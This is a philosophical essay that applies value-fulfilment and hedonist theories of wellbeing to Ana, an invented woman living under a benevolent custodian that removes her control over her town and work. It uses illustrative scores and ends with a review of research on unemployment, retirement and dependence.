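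Raibley might also say that a person keeps a value as long as she would act on it if she could. Ana would go back to the council tomorrow. But the man who cares about the rainforest might also act if he saw a way to help, so the forest would be one of his values too. He still wouldn't benefit when other people saved it, since he played no part. But if loggers destroyed it, he would apparently be harmed directly, and so would everyone who sincerely minds about distant wars and dying species but can't affect them. Raibley could avoid this by counting only values that have at some time shaped a person's life. Ana's value would count because she spent years going to meetings, while the man's wouldn't because he has never done anything similar. This seems the most promising repair, though it makes the harm to Ana depend on her history as well as on what she can do now.

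Finally, Ana has missed the benefits she would have had if she had kept her say and used it. This is true even if she no longer has the value, and it may be enough to show that the second custodian made her life worse than it would have been. It does not show that anything in her present life is bad for her. To show that, the theory would have to count having values as part of wellbeing, as Raibley's later theory does, though he adopted it for other reasons.

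### Lynn and Claudia

Raibley gives up the first theory as it stands largely because of people who live up to values that do not suit them. One is Lynn, a character from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is horrified. She wants never to act on her desires for women, regards those desires as alien to her, and treats her wish not to act on them as a reason for what she does. This wish could pass all of Raibley's tests for a value. The theory would then imply that she benefits from avoiding the relationships she would most enjoy.

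The other is Claudia, a lawyer invented by Daniel Haybron. Claudia values wealth and status more than happiness, and has plenty of both, but her work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter, and she would see such work as perfectly worthwhile, but she does not regret her choice. Her case is a problem for the first theory, which makes her life look very good because she is realising most of what she cares about. Raibley does not claim that her life is going badly overall.

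One could reply that neither woman is well enough informed, and that Lynn would change her mind if she knew more. Raibley thinks it is risky to count on this. If the theory required so much information that Lynn had to change her mind, her good could depend on the attitudes of somebody very unlike her, which would bring back the problem of alienation.

Raibley asks why values should matter to wellbeing at all, and answers that they make it possible to act effectively over a long time. They usually draw on a good deal of information, people can plan with them, and they usually fit a person's emotions well enough to keep her going when things get difficult. Values cannot matter simply because people have reflected on their desires and approved of them, since people can make the same mistakes in reflection as in forming desires. On Raibley's view, success by the standards of one's values is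 normally a good sign of how well one's life is going. But a value loses some of its authority when it conflicts with parts of a person's nature that she cannot easily change.

### Wellbeing as partly a disposition

Raibley's first amendment is that a person's wellbeing depends both on whether she is realising her values through her own activity and on whether she is stably disposed to do so. A disposition is a matter of how something would behave in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

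Whatever gives her this disposition is then also part of her wellbeing. Physical and psychological health, good judgment, and emotions that help her to act are good for her in themselves. On the first theory, many of these would be only means to success. The amendment also helps the theory deal with anorexia. Even if a woman who starves herself is lucky enough to keep her job and her friends, her success is precarious, and on the amended theory that precariousness is bad for her in itself.

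Hedonists and many others reject this. On their view, if a reckless man narrowly escapes a life full of pain by luck, his recklessness has done him no harm. They can argue that the basic ingredients of a good life should be things people want for their own sake, like pleasure, whereas people usually want prudence for what it brings. They can also argue that someone who cares only about her own welfare has no reason to care about what might have happened, because she will never experience it.

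Raibley answers that people may want wellbeing for its own sake without wanting each of its ingredients that way. He also points out that people often do not know which of several nearby possibilities will become actual, so they have good reason to care about all of them. The concept of wellbeing may reflect this uncertainty, especially as doctors and psychiatrists use it. This second answer is weaker than the first. Uncertainty gives a homeowner good reason to buy fire insurance, but if her house never burns down, she may have been no worse off without it. Raibley says only that his replies should earn the view a hearing. The best support for the view is probably how people talk about health. A man with a weak heart who has never had symptoms is in poor condition today, and his doctor would still think so if he died in a car crash before he had any.

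### The model agent

Even with this amendment, Claudia seems to be doing too well, since she may have learned to manage her anxiety and succeed quite reliably. Raibley therefore proposes to judge a person's life by how closely it resembles that of a model agent. The model agent has a rich set of values, realises them, and has the health, habits and emotions that make further success likely. Her values are coherent, so she can realise them together over time, and they respond to evidence about the world and herself. Her drives and feelings conflict little with one another or with the values she consciously holds, and she lives a normal human span. Anything that brings a person closer to this model is directly good for her, and anything that takes her further away is directly bad.

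Lynn and Claudia both depart from the model because their values conflict with their emotions or drives. Lynn's values also fail to respond to evidence, such as the fact that many gay people live happy lives. The same approach could imply that some contented people under custody are not doing well. Suppose a neighbour of Ana's comes to value a life of complete leisure, but is restless and gloomy whenever he has nothing to do. He might be doing well on the first theory, but he isn't by the standard of the model, even if he sincerely says he cares about leisure.

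The model also gives a better account of people who have lost their values. Raibley discusses Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease described by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo hums over a book but can't keep her place, draws the same picture at every art class and loves peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Her carer called her one of the happiest people he had known. But she can no longer identify with her wants over time or treat them as reasons, so she has no values, and Raibley denies that she is doing well. His 2010 paper adds that a life without values may be positively bad. A custodian that left people cheerful but unable to value anything would therefore seriously harm them, even if it frustrated nobody.

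Ana's case is less extreme, because if she gives up on the town but keeps her daughter, her friends and the cello, she still has a rich set of values and remains fairly close to the model. Since a model agent's values respond to evidence, giving up a hopeless one may even show that she is functioning well. Raibley similarly says that a person who becomes disabled is probably worse off at first, but can reduce the harm by caring more about things that do not require the lost ability, and may end up doing very well. This is easier to accept about blindness than about a vote that the custodian took away and could give back. The model implies that making people stop valuing one thing may do them little harm, though it can explain why it is terrible to make them stop valuing anything at all.

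For Raibley, an emotion is appropriate when it disposes a person to act successfully on her values in her circumstances. Fear of losing a friend may lead someone to repair the friendship. Ana's anger at losing her vote would be appropriate if it helped to get the vote back. If nothing could get it back, the anger would have no such use, so powerlessness removes part of the case for being angry about it. Raibley also allows that a person who suffers repeated failures may be better off feeling less than her situation warrants.

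This does not mean that a custodian could do people good simply by calming them. Raibley imagines Robert, a depressed and unemployed man who becomes permanently jolly on a new antidepressant. Robert chuckles when the bank tells him he is about to lose his house, and when he hears that his brother has died, he suggests going to the cinema. Raibley denies that the drug has benefited Robert and thinks he is doing badly, because he does not protect the things he cares about. Raibley also denies that the effortless calm produced by soma, the drug in Huxley's *Brave New World*, has any direct benefit, since it inclines people to do nothing. However, a custodian that drugged its residents might already have removed most of the problems they could have acted on. The objection would then have to be that they were no longer inclined to pursue anything, including the music and friendships still open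 to them.

### Depending on the custodian's goodwill

Suppose Ana is healthy, plays the cello every day and loves it. The custodian owns the cello and could take it away, but never does. Whether this insecurity is bad for her on Raibley's theory depends on what counts as part of her disposition to realise her values.

Most of what Raibley writes suggests that the disposition belongs to the person herself. He lists health, happiness, rationality, optimism and good judgment as its supports. He calls good relationships "distal supports", meaning more distant ones, and says they are sometimes good in themselves and sometimes only as means. On this reading, Ana's disposition to play well lies mainly in her hands, her training and her love of music. The custodian's power over the cello does not change any of these, and its medical care may improve them. Custody could still do damage over time because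 unused skills fade, and after ten years without a class, Ana might no longer be much of a teacher.

But Raibley also says that a stably disposed person needs "redundant strategies, capabilities, and resources". Resources are often outside the person, and redundancy means having another way to succeed when one fails. Before the custodian came, Ana could have borrowed a cello from a friend, bought one or joined an orchestra in another town, but now she has only one supplier. If resources count, a custodian can weaken her disposition without changing her body or mind.

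This reading makes less difference than it first appears to, because Raibley asks only that people be able to realise their values in situations that are likely to arise. Dependence would therefore be bad for Ana only in so far as it was risky. Her position is bad if the custodian might well change its mind. But if the custodian is extremely reliable, there may be no likely situation in which she would need a second cello. She might even be more secure than before, when a burglary or a lost job could have left her without a cello.

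Another of Raibley's examples supports this conclusion. A woman lives alone in a concrete bunker, with tubes to feed her and a button that stimulates her brain, and she values only the resulting pleasure. Raibley says the problem is that, without a changing environment and other people, she may lose the ability to think about who she is and what she has reason to do, and would then have no values at all. The problem, he says, is not that her food might run out or that an earthquake might strike. This is a good objection to life in the bunker, but a custodian could meet it by giving Ana a lively town and plenty of company.

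Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which Sparrow applies to AI, requires a different sort of security. Ana must not depend on the custodian's will at all, however unlikely it is to change. Suppose Ana could lose her cello either in an earthquake or because the custodian has a change of heart. Raibley's range of possible situations depends on probability, so on his view the more probable of the two is the greater threat to her wellbeing. Only the custodian makes her unfree in Pettit's sense, because his account depends on who controls the outcome.

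A defender of agency theories could combine the two by saying that people function well as agents only if they can realise their values whatever a more powerful party wants. But this needs an argument, because Pettit's reasons concern people's standing in relation to one another, and a woman with a kind and reliable custodian may be no less effective at planning, choosing and carrying things through. Her functioning does suffer if she worries about the custodian or tries to please it. Without such effects, the extra requirement seems to add a concern for freedom that doesn't follow from the theory itself.

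Security can also matter as part of something a person values. Pettit finds the same pattern in friendship. Someone who helps only while it suits him is not much of a friend, even if it always suits him. So if Ana values friendship and has only the custodian for company, she may fail to get what she values even though she is always treated kindly. Her relationship with her daughter is different because it depends on whether the daughter would stand by her. The custodian's power to separate them does not make their love less real. If Ana values independence itself, the custodian's power frustrates her directly, but then her wellbeing suffers because she cares about independence, not because every agent needs it.

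Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses people's advantage by what they are able to do, may seem better suited to this problem. Raibley points out that his own theory requires success as well as the ability to succeed, and that it concerns what a person values, while Sen's concerns what she has reason to value. Suppose the custodian closes the roads out of town. On Sen's approach, this is a loss for everyone who has reason to value being able to leave. On Raibley's, it matters much less for a resident who has never cared about leaving, unless she might need the road for something she does care about.

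### Life stories and human capacities

Other accounts agree that agency matters to wellbeing but explain why differently. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley compares his view with those of Antti Kauppinen and Connie Rosati, who both hold that a good life depends partly on how its events fit together as a story.

Kauppinen thinks that meaning is part of what makes a life good for a person, and that a life has more meaning when later activities build on earlier ones. He and Raibley both think that radically disconnected or conflicting pursuits make a life worse, even in the rare case where they do not reduce the total amount of success. But Kauppinen also cares about how valuable a person's goals are, which Raibley does not. In a later version of his view, the value of an event for a person is a product of three factors:

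*value of the event = its contribution to her goals × the value of those goals × how far she deserves the success*

A person deserves a success to the extent that she earned it by exercising her abilities as an agent. If the custodian hands Ana something she was aiming at, the last factor is zero, and so is the product. The formula therefore implies something like the own-activity condition, but as a matter of degree. It also gives Ana credit for successes she had help with. If the custodian builds a concert hall and Ana fills it by playing well, she has earned much of the success that the hall made possible.

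On Kauppinen's view, it matters when custody begins. Ana has spent about twenty years learning to teach, and part of the value of those years lay in what they were leading to. That part is lost if she never teaches again and does nothing else with what she learned. If she uses it to write a history of the school or to coach young cellists, those years still contribute to the rest of her life. A 20-year-old who grows up under the custodian has less past effort to waste, but she may find it harder to choose projects in which her own abilities make much difference.

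For Kauppinen, these connections are matters of fact, whatever story the person tells about them. Rosati thinks that how people understand their lives as stories itself adds or takes away value. On her view, two retired teachers under the same custodian could differ in wellbeing because one sees her career as complete and the other sees it as cut short. This fits how people often talk about retirement. A custodian would also have an easier way to help Ana, because it could encourage her to see its arrival as the happy end of her working life. On Kauppinen's view, this would change nothing unless she also did something with what she had learned.

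Perfectionists hold that people live well by developing and exercising human capacities such as reason and skill. This is closer to Raibley's model than hedonism is, but it can make custody look better than his theory does. A custodian could set residents demanding puzzles, train them in music and send Ana the pupils who only pretend to struggle. She would really be exercising her patience and ingenuity, even though the pupils learned nothing. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that one form of perfectionism is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure, which matters a great deal to achievement and knowledge. Raibley can agree, because Ana would need children who could learn from her, rather than sham pupils, to realise her value of teaching.

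## Why these theories usually rate custody lower than hedonism does

A custodian can make Ana's days more pleasant and still leave her worse off by her own values. On Raibley's first theory, how well a stretch of her life goes depends mainly on the sum of her successes and failures in fulfilling her values, each weighted by how important that value is to her. Raibley says "mainly" because many supporters of such theories think that pain and anxiety are also bad in themselves.

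People can realise a value more or less fully, so a usable version of the theory needs a measure of degree as well. The simplest version multiplies the two:

*wellbeing = the sum, over all her values, of importance × degree of realisation*

The degree is 1 for complete success, 0 for neither success nor failure, and −1 for complete failure. This is cruder than anything Raibley proposes. In his 2010 paper, he expects a value's importance to depend on how strong the person's attitude is and how stably she identifies with it, but he does not offer a full theory of weights.

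### Ana's scores before and under custody

Ana and the numbers in this example are invented. Before the custodian came, she was close to her daughter but often too busy to see her. She played the cello passably, had a bad back, taught fairly well and occasionally got her way at council meetings. Under custody she sees more of her daughter, practises the cello more and is in perfect health. She still gives a few lessons, but she knows that her pupils learn more from the custodian, and she has no say in how the town is run.

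| Value | Importance | Degree before | Score before | Degree under custody | Score under custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| The cello | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Health | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Teaching | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| A say in the town | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 10 | | 5.3 | | 1.8 |

If health that somebody else supplies does not count, the formula gives her a total of 0.8 under custody, about two thirds lower than before. But her average pleasure rises from 3 to 6 on a ten-point scale, so a hedonist would conclude that her life has become much better.

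The two scales have different units, so it would be meaningless to say that hedonism rates her life under custody 4.2 points higher than the other theory does. One can only compare the direction and rough size of the change within each theory. Here the direction differs, which matters more than a difference in size because the two theories would support opposite choices for anyone deciding, for Ana's sake, whether to put her under custody.

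Much of her loss comes from the negative entries. If failing at a value scored zero instead, she would score 4.8 under custody, only half a point less than before. Some failures do seem to deserve a score below zero, since a woman who wants a say and never gets one is worse off in that respect than a neighbour who never wanted one. But it is hard to know how far below zero to put them.

The formula also favours people with many values. Suppose a neighbour cares only about his daughter, his cello and his health, gives them the same weights as Ana and does as well at them as she did before custody. He scores 3.5 to her 5.3, although he has reached 58 per cent of his highest possible score and she only 53 per cent of hers. Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer raise a related objection, that no desire theory can plausibly explain how a person's level of wellbeing depends on her desires when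 she gains or loses some. *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2021) defends subjectivists against it. Ana's scores avoid this problem as long as she keeps the same five values with the same weights.

Raibley (2012) argues in *Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism* that additive theories, which sum wellbeing over time, imply that lives full of incoherent plans and rapidly changing projects go surprisingly well. This is one of his reasons for preferring to judge a life as a whole. Under an additive theory, a custodian could raise Ana's lifetime total by giving her a new hobby every month, provided she briefly valued each one and became good at it.

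### Where the difference comes from

Custody adds 1.3 points to Ana's score through her daughter, the cello and her health, and takes away 4.8 through teaching and the town. Under hedonism, these losses matter only as far as they make her days less pleasant, which may not be by much. If she spent three hours a week at council meetings, they took up less than 3 per cent of her waking life. A hedonist who measures pleasure by its intensity and duration will usually find that better food, better sleep and more music easily make up for losing them. But her say in the town accounts for a fifth of the total importance of her values.

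Strength of feeling at a given moment is a poor guide to importance. Raibley gives the example of a diner who, while waiting for the ketchup, may want it more intensely than she wants any of her long-term goals. Theories based on values discount such desires because nobody regards a passing wish for ketchup as part of who she is.

Tiberius points out in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* that values also have standards that experience alone cannot meet. Suppose the custodian staged Ana's lessons and council meetings so convincingly that she thought she was doing as well at both as she ever had. She would put her score at 6.6, but her real score would still be 1.8. Her pleasure might rise above 6, and ordinary hedonism would count all of it.

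The own-activity condition accounts for a smaller part of the difference. Ana loses the single point she would otherwise get for health, and she could regain some of it by exercising, because Raibley requires only that she make some contribution. The condition would matter far more for someone who mostly valued outcomes, such as a man who wanted a clean town, an education for its children and safety for his family. A custodian could bring about all of these without the man contributing anything.

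A similar point applies to passing desires, which the formula leaves out. Raibley imagines a woman who sees a crate of apples at a market, wants one, buys it and eats it. On his later theory this benefits her a little, because she succeeds at something she set out to do. If a custodian anticipated her wish and put an apple in her hand, she would enjoy it just as much without having done anything. A life under custody might contain thousands of these pleasures, and an agency theory would give them less weight than hedonism does.

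Values that consist in having control make the largest difference in Ana's case, because better provision does nothing to fulfil them. Suppose the custodian gave her a perfect relationship with her daughter, made her a superb cellist and kept her completely healthy. She would score 6 for these three values but still lose 3 for teaching and the town, leaving a total of 3.0, well short of her old score of 5.3. To bring her back to 5.3 without giving her a say, the custodian would have to perfect all three and also let her teach slightly better than she used to. Giving back some of the control it had taken would be much easier.

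### Custody and the model agent

Raibley's later theory compares Ana with the model agent, who realises her values and can reliably continue to do so. This comparison includes some benefits of custody that the formula leaves out.

| Feature of the model agent | Likely effect of custody on Ana |
|---|---|
| Realises her values | Better for her daughter and the cello, much worse for teaching and the town |
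| Good physical health | Better |
| Emotions that help her to act | Less worry about illness and money, but possibly less drive |
| Skills and resources for future success | Worse if unused skills fade or the custodian might withdraw its support |
| Values she can realise together | Less competition for her time, but her wish for a say is now hopeless |
| Values that respond to evidence | Little change, unless the custodian controls what she learns |
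| Little conflict between values and feelings | Worse if she goes on teaching and resents it |
| A normal human lifespan | More likely |

Raibley does not assign weights to these features. He calls realising one's values a central aspect of agency, and says that a change harms a person in proportion to how far it moves her from the model agent. In "Happiness is not Well-Being", he adds that one has to consider the whole person, including how her mental and physical conditions affect one another. Good medical care could improve almost every row of the table for someone with a painful chronic illness, so she might resemble the model agent more closely under custody than before. Ana had only a bad back, and she has lost two of her main activities, so she has probably moved away from the model, though perhaps not as far as the drop from 5.3 to 1.8 suggests.

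Raibley connects the model to the work of the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who think that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. He takes competence to mean realising one's values effectively and robustly, and Ana has clearly lost some of that. Autonomy in this sense means acting on values one identifies with, which is easier for her to keep. She acts autonomously whenever she plays Bach because she loves it, even in a town she has no power over. Relatedness, or loving and caring ties to other people, could even improve, since she sees more of her daughter.

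Suppose Ana would have lived another 40 years without the custodian and will live another 60 with it. If her yearly scores simply add up, the extra 20 years do not make up for her lower value fulfilment under custody. She gets 108 points with the custodian and 212 without it, although her total pleasure triples from 120 to 360. She would need about 118 years under custody to reach 212 points, and would then be 163. On Raibley's later theory, it is doubtful that the extra decades would help her catch up at all, because the model agent lives only a normal human lifespan.

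### When the difference disappears

Value fulfilment theories do not rate custody lower for everybody. If Ana had never cared about having a say in the town, she would have scored 4.7 before custody and 3.8 under it, and most of the gap would be gone. If she hadn't cared about teaching either, custody would raise her score from 3.5 to 4.8, or to 3.8 without counting the health that the custodian provides. Custody could therefore improve the lives of people whose values are mostly private, and they might well want it.

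This can happen even when people care somewhat about control. If we leave out teaching and suppose that a say in the town mattered to Ana only as much as her health, with a weight of 1, she would score 3.8 both before and under custody. Someone who goes to one council meeting a year and complains about the result may be in roughly this position.

The difference also shrinks if Ana values enjoyment itself. Most people do, and Raibley accepts that cultivating happiness benefits those who value it. Suppose enjoyment has a weight of 2 for Ana and she realises it to a degree of 0.3 before custody and 0.6 under it. Her totals become 5.9 and 3.0, so the gap falls from 3.5 to 2.9. The gap would close only if enjoyment had a weight of nearly 12, more than her other five values combined. Someone with those weights would be close to living by hedonism, and value fulfilment theories would rate her life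 much as hedonism does.

The theories also agree if powerlessness makes Ana miserable. If her average pleasure fell from 3 to 2 because she lay awake wondering what the custodian would do next, hedonists would object to custody too. But the custodian could meet their objection by making her feel secure, even with a drug. On the formula, she would still be failing at two things she values, so value theorists would still object.

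### Which alternatives count?

Tiberius writes that the best life for a person is the one with the most value fulfilment she can get "given her personality and environment". One could read this as meaning that how well Ana is doing depends on how close she comes to the best life available under custody. If that life would score 3.0, Ana's 1.8 puts her at 60 per cent. The custodian could raise the percentage by removing opportunities. If it closed the concert hall and the music school before she had used either, the best life open to her might fall to 1.8, which would put her at 100 per cent without her having gained anything.

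Tiberius probably doesn't mean this. In the same paper she says that a life goes well to the extent that a person pursues and fulfils suitable values, and she makes no allowance for a poor environment. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a definition from her 2018 book, about fulfilling our values over the long term, which doesn't mention the environment either. The environment matters when someone is choosing what to do, because it is no use advising Ana to pursue a life she can't have, but identifying the best option in a bad situation doesn't make the situation good.

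Raibley draws the same distinction in the case of Margo, the contented woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her life may be going as well as a life with that illness can, but he denies that it is going well. Likewise, Ana may do all she can with her life under custody and still be worse off than before.

Comparing her life with the best life in any environment would be the opposite mistake, because nearly everyone does badly by that standard. It is more useful to compare it with the life she would otherwise have had. Ben Bradley, a hedonist whose work Raibley discusses, measures the value of an event for a person by the difference between how well her life goes with the event and how well it would have gone without it. Other theories of wellbeing can use the same principle. If Ana would have kept her old life, custody lowers her score by 3.5 points. If the town was about to collapse into a civil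 war that would have left her at −2, custody raises her score by 3.8 points. One can therefore be grateful to a custodian for rescuing people and still think that those people could be doing much better.

### Is custody worse than death?

Ana's score of 1.8, or 0.8 if her health does not count, is still positive because she loves her daughter, plays well and succeeds more than she fails. If she died, she would have no more successes or failures, and she would score zero for the years she lost. Tiberius calls life a necessary condition of value fulfilment. Raibley treats death as a major departure from the model agent, so on his theory, too, Ana has a good deal to lose by dying.

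Raibley thinks a life can be "positively bad" for someone. His examples are having no values, failing at what matters most, or being physically infirm, chronically unhappy and in poor mental health. Most of this does not apply to Ana, but it could apply to someone who cared about self-government above everything else. If the other numbers stayed the same, Ana's total would become negative if the weight of her say in the town rose above 3.8, considerably more than the weight she gives her daughter. If health did not count, the threshold would be 2.8, slightly less than she gives her daughter. A few people may care about politics this much. Even for them, a negative score now would not mean that death was better, because they might later regain control or find other things to care about.

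Some people would still choose to die rather than live without political freedom. In a second version of Raibley's example, the dissident protests even though she knows the state will execute her. She would probably have realised her values more overall if she had done something else and lived a normal lifespan. Her protest may be admirable, but it sacrifices her own wellbeing. So if someone would rather die than submit to a custodian, that is weak evidence that death would be better for her.

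The *James Dean effect* is a harder case for this view. Many people judge that a short, triumphant life would be worse if it continued with some mediocre but pleasant years. They might also think that Ana's life would be better if it ended while she was still a respected teacher. Bradley replies that James Dean's early death makes for a better story, but that this has nothing to do with whether it was better for him. If the extra years would have been good, losing them was bad for him by the difference principle. This seems right about Ana, who would have more time with her daughter. But philosophers who think the shape of a life matters to wellbeing in itself need not agree.

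### The case for hedonism

Hedonists can accept that something is wrong with Ana's position but deny that her life is worse for her. It may be unjust that nobody asked for her consent, and undignified for an adult to have no say in the rules she lives under. Her life may have less meaning now that nobody needs her to teach. Raibley himself warns against confusing wellbeing with meaning, virtue or what makes a life enviable, since people care about these things and may envy lives that contain them. Hedonists can add that people who imagine life under a custodian find it hard to set these concerns aside, so their low opinion of it may have little to do with wellbeing.

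Value theorists can reply with cases that involve no injustice, such as Margo's. She seems very happy, perhaps happier than before she became ill. If hedonism were true, anyone who loved her would have had some reason, for her own sake, to want her to get the disease. Raibley thinks her family could only take such a suggestion as a cruel joke. The hedonist can answer that her family miss the woman they knew and confuse their own loss with hers. But many people would not want the illness for themselves either, even if they knew it would be painless and their families would cope.

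Hedonists can also revise their account of pleasure. Fred Feldman bases wellbeing on being pleased or displeased about facts rather than on pleasant sensations. Ana's wellbeing then falls whenever the thought of her lost vote displeases her, however comfortable she is. Feldman also describes a version for people who worry about false pleasures, which multiplies the value of enjoying something that isn't real by 0.01. Under this version, Ana would gain almost no wellbeing from enjoying lessons with sham pupils. Raibley notes that Feldman does not seem to favour it. These changes bring hedonism closer to value fulfilment, but Ana's lack of a say still does not lower her wellbeing while she is absorbed in her cello.

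Raibley's main objection to such theories rests on the case of a person who finds the idea of ecstasy induced by drugs or electricity repugnant, but is tricked or forced into spending the rest of her life in it. Hedonism seems to imply that her life goes wonderfully from then on. Roger Crisp, another hedonist, could say that she enjoys the experience less because she does not want it. Raibley replies that pleasure so intense would leave her unable to reflect on whether she wanted it. A hedonist might also say that the example is disturbing because of the force and deceit. But if a brain injury had the same effect, most people would probably still think it a misfortune for her, although they might be less sure.

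Hedonism is also easier to apply. It has one good to measure, while the value formula needs a weight and a degree for each value, and nobody can observe that Ana's say in the town has an importance of exactly 2. Van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025), in *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between*, argues that theories with a single good can better explain how wellbeing comes in degrees than theories that combine several, though the existing single-good theories have problems of their own. Value fulfilment is arguably also a single good, but people achieve it in very different ways. The difficulty of measuring it is a reason to distrust the exact size of Ana's loss, but less of a reason to doubt that she has lost something, because nearly any weights that reflect how much she cares about teaching and the town give the same result.

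### The experience machine in experiments

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against hedonism, but experiments suggest that it is weaker than it seems. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of students would refuse to plug in. Their refusals may partly reflect status quo bias, since plugging in means giving up one's current life and people tend to prefer what they already have.

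Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the choice to test how much this matters. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living on a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent among students told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half among those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as the original argument suggests, far more of this last group should have left.

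Weijers also tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger. The stranger learns that he has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that most of his best experiences happened on the machine. When students had to say which life would be better for the stranger himself, 55 per cent chose the machine.

These results seriously weaken the claim that nearly everyone rejects the machine because it would be bad for them, but they do not show that most people are hedonists. More than half of De Brigard's students chose to leave the machine for a reality they knew nothing about, which is a strange choice for anyone who cares only about pleasure. Some may have had reasons unrelated to their own wellbeing, such as curiosity or a duty to their real families. Such reasons explain less well why 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose reality as the better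 life for a stranger. The prison result is not evidence for hedonism, because a prisoner fails at most of what he values, so a value theorist might also stay on the machine.

The apparent bias may also partly reflect what people value. A person who has lived on a machine for years may have come to love the people she believes are there and to care about her projects there. Her wish to stay would then come from her values, even if the machine cannot really fulfil them. Likewise, Ana's reluctance to give up her town for a more comfortable life may not be an error, because on Tiberius's theory her attachment to the town helps determine what is good for her.

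The experiments bear only indirectly on custody, because the machine deceives its users and Ana's custodian need not deceive her. If contact with reality had no value in itself, hedonists would have a good answer about the sham pupils, but Ana's complaint about the town would still stand, since she knows the facts and objects to them. To test for status quo bias about custody, researchers could ask people who grew up under a custodian whether they would give up some comfort for a say. If most refused, a hedonist could take that as support, but the refusals might only show that the custodian had shaped what these people cared about.

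The strongest remaining argument for value fulfilment rests on a condition that Raibley accepts from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, not on surveys or on how outsiders feel about custody. The condition is that a theory must make a person's wellbeing depend on what she cares about and thinks matters. Hedonism partly meets it, because hardly anyone is indifferent to her own pleasure. But hedonism also implies that not getting a say is no loss to Ana unless it makes her feel worse, even though she thinks it is one of the ways her life has gone badly. Hedonists can reject the condition and say that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, but they then have to explain why Ana should believe them.

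## Evidence from people who are provided for but have little control

Nobody has lived under a custodian like Ana's, but many people depend on others for their living, and researchers have asked many of them how their lives are going. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought much of this research together in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. They compared unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, stay-at-home mothers, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states, using studies from OECD countries, China, India and the Gulf. Psychologists have also run experiments in nursing homes, where staff decide much of what happens in a resident's day.

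Chan and colleagues wrote a narrative review, choosing and interpreting studies by their own judgement instead of following a fixed protocol. They searched academic databases, then searched again to fill gaps. They prioritised meta-analyses, studies that follow the same people for years, and natural experiments such as plant closures. Such a review is better at finding patterns that recur in very different groups than at estimating the size of any one effect.

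### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the studies measure affective, evaluative or eudaimonic wellbeing. Affective wellbeing is a person's mood, or how often she feels happy, calm, sad or angry. Evaluative wellbeing is how satisfied she is with her life as a whole. Eudaimonic wellbeing is how far she realises her potential, and researchers usually measure it by asking about purpose, personal growth and autonomy.

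Mood is close to what hedonists care about. Life satisfaction seems closer to value fulfilment, because people usually judge it by comparing their lives with their own standards, though they can get the comparison wrong, as Ana would if her pupils were fake. Some eudaimonic scales include questions about autonomy because their designers counted it as part of wellbeing, so a person who loses control will score lower partly because of how the scale defines wellbeing.

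None of these scales measures value fulfilment itself. The studies can show how people react to losing control, which matters on every theory. They cannot show which theory is true, because a hedonist and a value theorist could accept all the results and still disagree about Ana.

Most of the groups also lack control over only one part of their lives.

| Group | What others provide | Control they lack | Control they usually keep |
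|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Benefits | Whether they work | How they spend their days |
| People forced to retire | A pension | When they stop working | How they spend their days |
| Financially dependent spouses | Money | An affordable way to leave | Varies with the marriage |
| Gulf citizens in state jobs | Well-paid jobs and subsidies | The terms the state offers | Much of their private lives |
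| Nursing-home residents | Food, housing and care | Much of the daily routine | Some personal choices |

Lottery winners lose no control, so they do not belong in the table, but they show what people do once they need money less.

### Mood and satisfaction without a job

In some of the research that Chan and colleagues cite, unemployed people report much the same average mood as people with jobs but are clearly less satisfied with their lives. Their moods are probably similar because many people do not enjoy working, and those without jobs can fill the time with leisure.

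Ana's invented scores followed a similar pattern, with her pleasure rising while her value fulfilment fell. A hedonist who looked only at average mood would have to say that unemployment does little harm to people who are supported, but hedonists can also consider its effects on health and lifespan. In a study of Danish plant closures, Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found that mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in that year and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. The risks of suicide and of hospitalisation for mental illness rose too. An early death deprives a person of the pleasure she would have had, so a hedonist can count it as a serious harm without giving work any value of its own. Denmark's strong welfare state did not prevent these deaths, which suggests that a secure income would not be enough to prevent such harm.

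How much of this would happen under a custodian depends on why unemployment hurts. The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that people miss what work gives them besides pay, namely a structure to the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. David Fryer blamed the lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan or act for themselves. When P. A. Creed and S. R. Macintyre tested both ideas on unemployed Australians, financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing, but lack of status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it. A custodian could remove the financial strain, and a choir or a football club could give the week some structure. It would be harder to give people status and a shared purpose when nobody needed their work.

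Status seems to matter a good deal. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they became significantly more satisfied with their lives. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant increase in benefits or social activities. Chan and colleagues infer that people suffer for being able-bodied and jobless until they reach an age when others no longer expect them to work. British data are consistent with this, since unemployment does less harm to people whose partners, or other adults in their household or region, are also out of work.

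So if a custodian made everybody's work unnecessary, much of the stigma might disappear. Ana could then become more satisfied with her life without getting back her class or her say in the town.

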